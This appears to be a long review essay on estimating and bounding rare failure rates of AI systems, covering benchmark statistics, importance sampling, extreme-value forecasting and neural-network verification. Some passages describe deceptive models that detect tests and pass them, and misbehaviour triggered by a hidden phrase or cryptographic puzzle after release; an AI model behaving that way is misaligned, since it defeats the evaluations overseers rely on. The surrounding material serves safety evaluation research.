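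No one measures whether level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, but there is evidence that the certification process works. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. The claim holds only if "failure" means a departure from the software's requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its requirements specified.

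AI developers cannot simply copy this approach. DO-178 relies on people inspecting the source code and tracing each part to a requirement, but Levy and Perl point out that a neural network's behaviour is spread across learned numbers that nobody can read this way. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the aviation figure only as an analogy. AI alignment lacks the accident statistics, clearly defined failures and stable conditions that would make such a number meaningful. Navaie does adopt aviation's principle that evidence should get stronger as the possible harm gets worse.

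### What a clean benchmark is worth

For AI evaluations, Kaur asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose that a model's true failure rate is either a worse value p₁ or a better value p₀. After n clean tests, the odds in favour of the worse rate change by the factor

((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^n.

Kaur works for a security company, which is a reason to check the figures, but they are correct. They are based on a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, the size of the widely used AdvBench, and on two failure rates, one half the other.

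| Worse and better rate | Factor applied to the odds of the worse rate | Chance of the worse rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

A clean run on 520 requests is good evidence about failures that happen once in a hundred requests, but almost no evidence about failures that happen once in ten thousand. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one failure in 174 requests.

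The factor depends on which rates we compare, and halving the rate is a modest difference. But even with a larger difference, a clean run on the benchmark is weak evidence about rare failures. If the alternative to a failure rate of 0.1% is a model that never fails, a clean run multiplies the odds of the 0.1% rate by 0.59.

How far the odds must change depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds. The odds of the worse rate must then fall a hundredfold. By Kaur's formula, this takes 915 failure-free tests when the worse rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

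Kaur finds that, at a failure rate of 1%, a clean run on 520 requests carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Both results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 requests and one with a 0.5% rate two or three times. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a good result can outweigh a bad one. At 0.1%, a single failure does count against the model and carries more evidence than a clean run.

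Skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a longer list of requests. Kaur gives an example, with invented numbers, of an expert team that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. The same drop would take about 4,400 clean requests at a rate of 0.1%. Five failed attempts by a team that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones would be weaker evidence than one by the first team. The hundreds of messages that a team sends in one attempt count as a single trial, because each depends on the replies to earlier ones. To find out how often a team succeeds against dangerous models, evaluators have to test it on a model they know to be dangerous, and Kaur reports that they almost never publish such results.

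### Certifying AI to a fixed failure probability

Levy and Perl propose certifying AI systems in two stages. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. The developer then uses statistical tools to show that the system's failure probability stays below that limit. Existing laws such as the European Union's AI Act require risky systems to be safe but do not specify an acceptable failure probability. The proposal's main attraction is that someone with public authority would have to choose one openly.

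To test an image classifier, the tool RoMA makes many small random changes to a picture and records the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each changed version. If these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA calculates the chance that the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer exceeds a chosen threshold. Its extension gRoMA averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

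Levy and Perl use the example of an automatic braking system that may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. They describe the procedure but report no measured failure rate. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 10^-9 with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10^18 samples, which would take some 73,000 years at a million samples a second. That is about 500 million times as many samples as the rule of three requires when testing produces no failures, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the fact that failures are rare.

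Assuming a bell curve does not avoid the need for so many samples, because one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle. A few thousand scores can show that the middle of the curve has the right shape while leaving the far end unknown. In one comparison on a language model, the tool estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true value was 94.61%. That is a good estimate, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the limit in the braking example. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that language models' scores often do not follow a bell curve, and that the certificate would not cover deliberate attacks. The scheme could work for limits such as one in a thousand, where ordinary sampling is enough. Methods that look inside the model or steer the sampling towards failures may work for lower limits.

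### The assumptions behind the bounds

All these calculations assume that tests resemble independent draws from future use. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the failure probability must stay constant, that the tester must notice every failure, and that nothing may carry over from one test to the next. A chatbot that forgets everything between conversations can meet the last condition if each conversation counts as one test, but an agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks cannot. An update also creates a new system, and the old system's failure-free tests don't by themselves put an upper limit on the new system's failure probability.

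Benchmarks often break the independence assumption because their writers produce many requests from a few templates. If requests come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, statisticians divide the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Kaur finds that the divisor is 3.4 for groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1. A benchmark of 520 requests then provides as much evidence as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

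A mismatch between tests and use can matter more. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% with the numbers reversed, and 90.7% on the mix of cats and dogs found in Germany. The upper bound does not cover inputs that the test could never include. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. The operating records show no failures because they contain no such input, but the software fails whenever a new user happens to enter it. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it stopped working soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

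Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found little overlap. This comparison does not show how well the benchmarks match real attackers' requests, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those requests.

The calculated upper bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the true bound is twice as high. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) had two AI judges sort 35,005 replies to harmful requests into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. The judges agreed on 89% of the replies, which was high because most replies were obvious refusals. Of the 2,915 replies that one judge labelled as full compliance, the other gave that label to fewer than half. Without human labels, nobody can tell which judge was right. One judge also gave different labels to identical replies.

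Larsen's main question was whether one reply per request is enough. Four small open models answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Some of these changes were only between refusals and partial answers, and when Larsen counted both as safe, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 25% to 11%. For one model, the label of a single reply matched the majority label of all 20 in 92.5% of cases. Larsen recommends at least three replies per request.

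Whether collecting several replies to each request helps depends on what the tester wants to know. To estimate the failure probability, one reply per request is enough if the requests come at random from the deployment distribution and the model uses its normal settings, since each test is then a fair sample of one use. Three hundred requests with one reply each are more informative than 30 with ten each. Labelling each request by its majority reply can mislead, because a request that draws a harmful reply three times in 20 counts as safe. Repeated replies matter when the tester is concerned with attackers, who can try again. Larsen calculated that half of the requests a model had complied with at least once would need no more than about two attempts on average to succeed.

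Testers also need to say what they are counting. In the Claude 2 test, Anthropic sampled five replies to each of the 328 requests, but the four failures are requests, not replies. If one bad reply was enough to make a request count as a failure, anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 replies could have been bad, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

Finally, the system has to behave the same way in tests as in use. Aircraft software does not try to detect whether it is being tested, but an AI model might. Navaie warns that a pass may itself be evidence of deception. The strength of that evidence depends on which honest model the deceptive one is compared with. Suppose a deceptive model recognises every test and always passes. An honest model with a failure rate of 1% passes 520 tests in a row only about 0.5% of the time, so a clean run is about 190 times as likely from the deceptive model. If the honest model fails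 only once in 10,000 requests, a clean run is just 1.05 times as likely from the deceptive one. If a dangerous model and a safe one are both certain to pass, a clean run of any length is no evidence of which one was tested.

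## Estimating failures too rare to observe

By the rule of three, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure to rule out a failure probability of one in a million. Estimating a rate that low takes even more tests, because ordinary sampling gives a useful estimate only after several failures. With language models, unlike flight software, anyone with access to the token probabilities can calculate how likely a model was to produce a given text. Testers can use this to collect failures from a system that fails often, then correct for the difference in how likely each system was to produce them. They can also measure how close each query came to causing a failure, and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

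### Importance sampling

Take one fixed query. Write p(x) for the chance that the deployed model gives the answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The query's elicitation probability is then

Σ p(x) · h(x), summed over all answers x.

Now suppose that testers also have a less safe variant of the model, which gives the answer x with probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

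Σ p(x) · h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the variant's answers in which each harmful answer counts as its weight, p(x)/q(x), instead of as 1. Testers can therefore estimate it by sampling k answers from the variant, adding up the weights of the harmful ones and dividing by k. This is called *importance sampling*. On average, the estimate equals the elicitation probability, provided that the variant can produce every harmful answer that the deployed model can.

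Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000. In 500 ordinary samples, the expected number of harmful answers is 0.05. About 95% of such runs contain none and give an estimate of zero, while a run with one harmful answer gives 1/500, which is 20 times too high. If the variant answers harmfully 20% of the time, 500 samples from it contain about 100 harmful answers. Their average weight is 10^-4/0.2, or 5 × 10^-4, so the estimate is

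100 × 5 × 10^-4 / 500 = 10^-4.

If all the weights were equal, the only error would come from the number of harmful answers, which varies by about 9% from run to run. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million samples to be as precise. In practice the weights differ a great deal, because each answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. A 5% difference at each of 200 tokens compounds to a factor of about 17,000.

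### What repeated sampling found

Angell and colleagues tried this on their 313 harmful requests and five small open models. As a reference, they had each model answer every request 10,000 times. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. The reference runs alone show how much harmful behaviour can be missed by testing each request only once.

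| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always takes the likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even the safety ranking of the models depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looks safer than Qwen2.5-7B in short runs but less safe after about 1,000 samples per request. The percentages in the last column would keep rising with more samples. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, and a request with a probability of one in 100,000 has a 10% chance. The elicitation probability doesn't depend on when the testers stop, which makes it a better measure to report.

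Importance sampling matched the reference rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates of around 10^-4. It also worked for two milder faults, flattering agreement and made-up facts, on small sets of harmless but leading questions. Its advantage over ordinary sampling was largest where the fault was rarest.

A 20-fold saving is far smaller than the 2,500-fold saving in the ideal case above. Uneven weights probably explain some of the difference, but so does the size of the reference run, since a method that needs 500 samples to match a run of 10,000 cannot show a saving of more than 20-fold. At a rate of 10^-4, the reference run contains only one harmful answer on average, and the comparison left out requests for which it contained none. The comparison is therefore good evidence about rates down to roughly one in a thousand and much weaker evidence below that,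 although some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10^-12.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied rarer events by choosing ones whose true probability they could establish independently. They tested more than 300 events on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The easiest events to verify concerned the presence of particular tokens. For those with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used to prepare the variant. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than 10^-7 fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 10^-9 from one of 10^-6, but not reliably from one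 of 10^-8.

A program can detect these events by checking whether a token is present, so they need no judge. Nobody has verified estimates this low for behaviours such as helping with a serious crime, where the judge's error rate may be far higher than the rate being estimated.

### Failures the variant never produces

Importance sampling is unreliable when the variant fails often but rarely in some of the ways the deployed model does. Suppose the deployed model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 5 × 10^-5. The variant gives the first kind 20% of the time and the second kind once in a million answers. Each answer of the second kind then has a weight of about 50, but a run of 500 samples has only a 0.05% chance of containing one. Nearly every run therefore gives an estimate of about 5 × 10^-5, half the true rate. About one run in 2,000 contains such an answer and gives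 an estimate near 0.1, a thousand times too high, which brings the average over all runs up to the true rate.

Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. It is hard to notice from the data because a run that misses the second kind of failure still has many hits with similar weights. The standard check tests whether a few weights dominate the rest, but it can only use the weights that the run produced. If the second kind made up 99% of the deployed model's failures, the typical estimate would be a hundred times too low but would look as reliable as an accurate one.

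Drawing a tenth of the samples from the deployed model would cap every weight at 10 and so prevent the wild overestimates. But testers would still find the second kind of failure only about once in 200,000 samples. Yang and colleagues also point out that earlier methods, including the one Angell and colleagues used, need some examples of the failure to prepare the variant, and these can be hard to collect when the failure is rare. Their own method does not need such examples.

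In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the deployed model, without using a variant. They pause the model at intervals while it writes and use signals from inside it to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in a failure. They then copy answers in the small groups that seem likely to fail and drop some from the large, harmless groups. The copies split their group's probability, so its total stays the same.

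For example, testers might have 1,000 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, of which ten look suspicious. They copy the ten until there are 500 and reduce the other 990 to 500. Each suspicious copy now has a weight of 0.01/500, or 1/50,000. If 5% of these copies end in harm, the run contains 25 harmful answers with a total weight of 1/2,000. If the testers had let the original ten continue without copying them, they would have seen an average of 0.5 harmful answers.

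Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the testers group the answers. If the definition of harm later changes, the same samples give an unbiased estimate for the new definition, whereas a variant prepared for the old one may hardly ever produce the new kind of failure. But being correct on average is no more reassuring here than it was for importance sampling, because the method keeps fewer answers from groups that look harmless, and a failure that looks harmless until its last sentence begins in one of those groups.

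### Extrapolating from the worst queries

All of this concerns one query at a time, but a developer also wants to know what will happen when users send a hundred times as many queries as the test contained. Jones and colleagues forecast this from the highest elicitation probabilities in the test, even when none of the test queries produced a bad answer.

They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

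ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises and has no upper limit. Let S(ψ) be the share of all queries that score above ψ. In a block of m queries, the chance that none scores above ψ is (1 − S(ψ))^m, which is close to e^(−m·S(ψ)) when S(ψ) is small. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the type called the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance that the maximum stays below ψ is

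exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)),

where μ and β are constants. Setting the two expressions equal gives m·S(ψ) = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), and taking logarithms gives

ln S(ψ) = −ψ/β + constant.

In the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a given value falls in a straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, then convert that score back into a probability.

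Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore that one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-2.67, or about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has at least 10^-1.78, or about 1.7%.

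Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, a probability that can be computed without sampling. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, including tests with as few as 100 queries, 72% were.

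The forecasts' average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. For forecasts of the worst of 10,000 queries, increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

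The direction of the errors matters for safety. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time, and its underestimates tended to be larger. A curve that fits typical queries well can be badly wrong about extreme ones. The difference between the methods was greater still when Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability. The line was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the bell curve by more than three.

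In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would produce answers containing it more than half the time.

The straight line is a pessimistic assumption. Because the score has no upper limit, the forecast probability of the behaviour on the worst query approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. In the example above, one query in about 2.4 billion would produce the behaviour half the time. A fitted line can therefore be used to estimate how many queries it will take to reach a failure, but it cannot show that a model is free of the behaviour.

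The forecast can also be far too optimistic if the tail changes shape beyond the range tested. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that switches off the model's safety training, and the other queries follow the fitted line. A test of 900 queries has a 1.8% chance of including the phrase, so the fit will almost certainly miss it, whereas 90,000 queries have an 83% chance of including it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and a popular service would require several more.

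### How long until the first unsafe answer

Some testers ask how many answers a user can expect to get before the first unsafe one. If each answer independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the average wait is 10,000 answers, but the chance that all the answers are safe drops below 90% once there are more than 1,053.

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) estimate a lower bound for each prompt on the wait, meaning the number of answers sampled until an unsafe one appears, without having to know the prompt's elicitation probability. They first train a model to predict the wait from the prompt's text. Since the predictions may be poor, they adjust them using a separate set of calibration prompts, sampling answers to each prompt up to a limit set beforehand. If no unsafe answer has appeared by then, they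 know only that the wait is longer. Medical researchers have the same problem when a patient leaves a trial alive, and the method uses their solution. If a prompt had a one-in-ten chance of being followed for long enough, it counts ten times, to represent similar prompts that were not. They then raise the predicted waits as far as they can while keeping the weighted share of prompts that produce an unsafe answer sooner than predicted at or below 10%.

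For a new prompt from the same source, the bound holds with a probability of at least 90%, less a margin that depends on the calibration data. With N calibration prompts and a largest weight of γ, the margin is

√((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / N),

where δ is the chance that the calibration set was unrepresentative enough to spoil the guarantee. With 20,000 prompts and δ at 5%, the margin is about 3 percentage points if every weight is 1, and about 17 points if weights reach 10. In an experiment with a small Llama model, a benchmark of toxic language and about 30 million sampled answers, the bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every sampling budget the researchers tried.

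Unlike the other methods, this one still works when a prompt's answers depend on one another, as they do when an attacker adapts to each refusal. But the 90% is an average over all prompts. If the bounds fail for 100 prompts in 1,000, all 100 could be among those with the longest predicted waits, which a developer would check least. Davidov and colleagues warn against assuming that the guarantee holds for such a group. They also relied on an automatic classifier to label toxic answers. The guarantee no longer holds if users start sending different prompts.

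The method also cannot provide very high assurance. Even with every weight at 1, it would take about 20 trillion calibration prompts to bring the margin below one in a million. The bounds are useful for deciding which prompts need closer monitoring, but they cannot replace an estimate of a catastrophic failure rate.

### Estimates without examples

Importance sampling depends on finding failures, and Alignment Research Center explains why testers may miss some of them. There are far too many inputs to search thoroughly, and attackers may search with more resources than the developer had. A capable system might also behave well on purpose whenever it suspects a test. It would still misjudge its situation on perhaps one in a trillion inputs. Testers would probably never see this happen, but it would be much more likely than a benign system hitting on a catastrophic plan by accident. An estimate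 that was wrong by several orders of magnitude might therefore still be enough to distinguish the two, as long as the judge had some chance of recognising the catastrophe.

The Center wants to calculate such probabilities from the structure of the network. In its example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once. If each is active on 1 input in 100, and they are independent, the chance is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, which is far too small to estimate by sampling. But this figure depends on the features being independent. If they always occurred together, the chance would be 1 in 100.

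A second example from the Center shows how easily a calculation can miss such a connection. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, then computes it again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the output is always 1. But a method that works through the network one layer at a time, keeping only a summary of each layer, treats the two results as independent coin tosses and estimates the probability of a 1 as one half.

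Wu and Hilton were the first to systematically compare methods for what they call *low probability estimation* in language models. Each method estimated how often a model's most likely next token would be a particular rare one, across three small models and eight kinds of random input. They chose tokens with true rates between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they measured with 4.3 billion samples per input type. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

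Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that led to the token. The other two needed no such inputs. One of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the model's final internal state into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any sample with the second part from any other, which turns n real samples into n² artificial ones. Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD clearly beat the fourth method, which fitted a bell curve and did little better than a constant guess.

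Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because searching for inputs that produce a rare output is sometimes hopeless. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a chosen result. Importance sampling would fail because it relies on finding such inputs, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2^-256 for the probability of any given code.

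Their ranking depended partly on how they scored the methods. When the true rate is p and the estimate is q, their score for the error is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty, so before scoring, every method's estimates were adjusted with a formula fitted to the true rates. A developer with a new model would not have those rates.

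*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that can handle zeros. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods did much worse, because they often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

The re-evaluation also introduced a method that estimates the rare event's probability in stages. It estimates the chance that an internal state gets part of the way towards producing the token, then the chance that such a state gets further, and so on, and multiplies these chances together. For example, nine stages with a one in ten chance each give 10^-9. The method samples these states from an approximation of the model's usual ones, so any error in the approximation's tails affects the estimate. Such errors caused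 some severe underestimates.

When the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method came first on two of the three models and roughly tied with QLD on the third. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD came first because it tended to overestimate. A regulator worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer QLD, but overestimating rare risks will also lead the regulator to reject some systems that are safe enough. The reference values are uncertain at these rates too, since 4.3 billion samples contain only about four instances of an event with a probability of 10^-9.

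All of these tests concern single tokens in small models with artificial inputs, and a developer could just block a single dangerous token. Longer behaviour, such as carrying out a plan, is much harder to analyse. Progress has been clearer for simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of neural network, with random parameters. It shows that a calculation from the parameters can estimate a network's expected output more accurately than random sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. The paper conjectures that calculations of this kind can match any other method of estimation, given information about how training or selection produced the parameters. Trained networks are harder because training can create dependencies that an assumption of independence overlooks.

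### When the inputs change

An elicitation probability applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, as different users might, without trying to get around the safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate for one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was 1.3 × 10^-7, but for the worst rewording it was 0.28, about two million times as high. A very low estimate for one wording therefore gives almost no assurance that the model will respond safely when a user words the question differently.

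Estimates for many wordings are more useful. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the rewritten requests to a test set and used it to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a wording above a given level of risk. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put versions of nearly every request in both sets, so the result supports forecasts about new phrasings of familiar requests more than about new kinds of request.

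A very low estimated failure rate may stay low even if the system's users change. A failure rate of 10^-15 on the test distribution would stay at or below one in a billion as long as no input became more than a million times as common as it was in that distribution. This is one reason to care about failures too rare to expect under the original distribution. The bound holds only if the test distribution gives some probability to every input that matters.

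The Alignment Research Center suggests widening the distribution of test inputs, either by adding random noise to ordinary inputs or by treating a team of attackers as a process that could produce many inputs beyond those it has tried. Adding noise may mostly produce gibberish, and neither method is certain to cover the inputs on which a deceptive system would misbehave. Such a system might act only when it receives the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve after its release. Testers can't include that solution in their distribution if they can't produce it. The Center hopes to build estimates that draw on all the information the system has about its future inputs, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

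## Counting unsafe inputs exactly and proving bounds on them

When a system is small enough, a computer can calculate its unsafe fraction exactly from the system itself. For example, a controller might add two sensor readings, each a 4-bit number from 0 to 15. There are 256 possible inputs, and a total of 29 or more is unsafe. Only 14 + 15, 15 + 14 and 15 + 15 reach that total. If every input counts equally, the unsafe fraction is 3/256, or about 1.2%.

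Formal verifiers, programs that check a design mathematically, usually determine whether any unsafe input exists. For this controller the answer is yes, and it would also be yes if 200 of the 256 inputs were unsafe. Counting the unsafe inputs is more informative, but the probability of failure also depends on how often each input occurs. If each sensor independently reads 15 in 99% of uses, the total is unsafe in at least 98% of uses, even though almost 99% of the possible inputs are safe.

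### The counting problem and its difficulty

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define the counting problem for deep neural networks (DNNs), which are networks with several layers. They take a trained network N, a condition P that picks out the inputs to consider, and a condition Q that describes unsafe outputs. The task is to find the number of inputs x for which

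P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold.

Dividing this number by the number of inputs that satisfy P gives the *violation rate*. Because network inputs are usually continuous, Marzari and colleagues round them to a fixed number of decimals, which makes the count finite. They also treat the violation rate as an estimate of the probability of an unsafe action, but the rate counts every rounded input equally, so this is right only if real inputs are spread evenly over the range.

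Deciding whether any unsafe input exists is already NP-complete. A fast method for it would give a fast method for every yes/no problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check, and nobody has found one. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to count the solutions. A problem in this class is #P-complete if a fast method for it would give fast methods for all the others.

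To prove that #DNN-Verification is #P-complete, Marzari and colleagues turn logical formulas into networks. In the problem 3-SAT, a formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins up to three variables or their negations with "or". An assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute a clause as

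y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one of the q's is 1, and 0 if they are all 0. The results for n clauses add up to n exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. If an output of n counts as unsafe, each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one unsafe input. A fast way to count unsafe inputs would therefore count satisfying assignments too, and that problem was already known to be #P-complete.

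The #P-completeness result still holds, but some running-time lower bounds are no longer supported because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. An OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. #P-completeness concerns the hardest networks, so a particular network's unsafe inputs may still be easy to count.

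### Splitting the input range

The exact algorithm uses a yes/no verifier to check whether a range of inputs contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If the verifier finds only one kind, the whole range is of that kind. If it finds both, the algorithm cuts the range in half and repeats both checks on each half.

In the sensor example, the first cut separates first readings of 0 to 7 from those of 8 to 15. The total in the lower half is at most 22, so all 128 of its inputs are safe. Cutting the upper half in the same way on the second reading shows that another 64 inputs are safe. After eight cuts, seven blocks contain the 253 safe inputs and two blocks contain the three unsafe ones.

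These blocks are more useful than the count because they show where the unsafe inputs are. Anyone who knows the deployment distribution can calculate the true failure probability by adding up the probabilities of the unsafe blocks instead of their sizes. A developer could also make the system reject those inputs.

In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals. The algorithm finds that 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs are unsafe, or 87.7%. But the running time grows quickly. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact count took between three and four hours. With five or ten inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

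Even the successful runs are not very impressive, because they used only two inputs. Two inputs rounded to three decimals allow about a million combinations, and an ordinary computer can run such a small network on all of them in seconds. An exact method would be more valuable with five inputs, which allow about 10^15 combinations, too many for a desktop computer to check one by one.

### A randomised count

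For larger networks, Marzari and colleagues propose an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples unsafe inputs from the current range, cuts the range at their median so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, the remaining range is small enough for the method to count its unsafe inputs exactly, and it multiplies that count by 2^s.

This is correct on average even if the cuts are badly placed. Each unsafe input survives s coin tosses with probability 1/2^s and then counts 2^s times, so its average contribution is exactly 1. A single run can still be far too high or too low. To get a lower bound, the method divides the estimate by 2^β, where β is a small positive number. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 2^β times its average with probability at most 2^−β, so this is also the largest possible chance that the reduced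 estimate is above the true rate. The method repeats the procedure t times and keeps the lowest result, which is too high only if every run was too high. The chance of this is at most

2^(−βt).

With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the probability that the lower bound on the violation rate is wrong is at most 2^−7, or about 0.8%. Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper bound. Each bound holds with probability at least 99.2%, and both hold with probability at least 98.4%.

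The main real-world test was ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system made up of 45 small networks with five inputs each. The safety property concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is far away and much slower.

| Network | Exact violation rate | CountingProVe bounds | CountingProVe time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 20.78% | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 minutes |
| Two inputs | 55.22% | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 minutes |
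| Five inputs | not finished in 24 hours | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 minutes |
| Ten inputs | not finished in 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu network 2.7 | not finished in 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 minutes |

Across 34 ACAS Xu networks, CountingProVe's bounds were 2.83 percentage points apart on average and took about four hours per network. Simple random sampling does better, since at a violation rate of 3%, roughly a thousand random inputs give a 99% confidence interval of about the same width, and a million narrow it to less than 0.1 points. CountingProVe used up to three million sampled unsafe inputs just to place its cuts. Its guarantee is also statistical, so the extra computation does not make its result more certain.

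Sometimes it is better to ask whether any input violates a property than to count how many do. For ACAS Xu network 3.3, a standard verifier proved in 74 seconds that no input violates the property. CountingProVe took about four hours and only narrowed the violation rate to between 0% and 2.54%.

### Bounding one prompt's answers

Language models have far too many possible inputs for this kind of counting. For a single prompt, however, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's token probabilities to compute guaranteed bounds on the elicitation probability.

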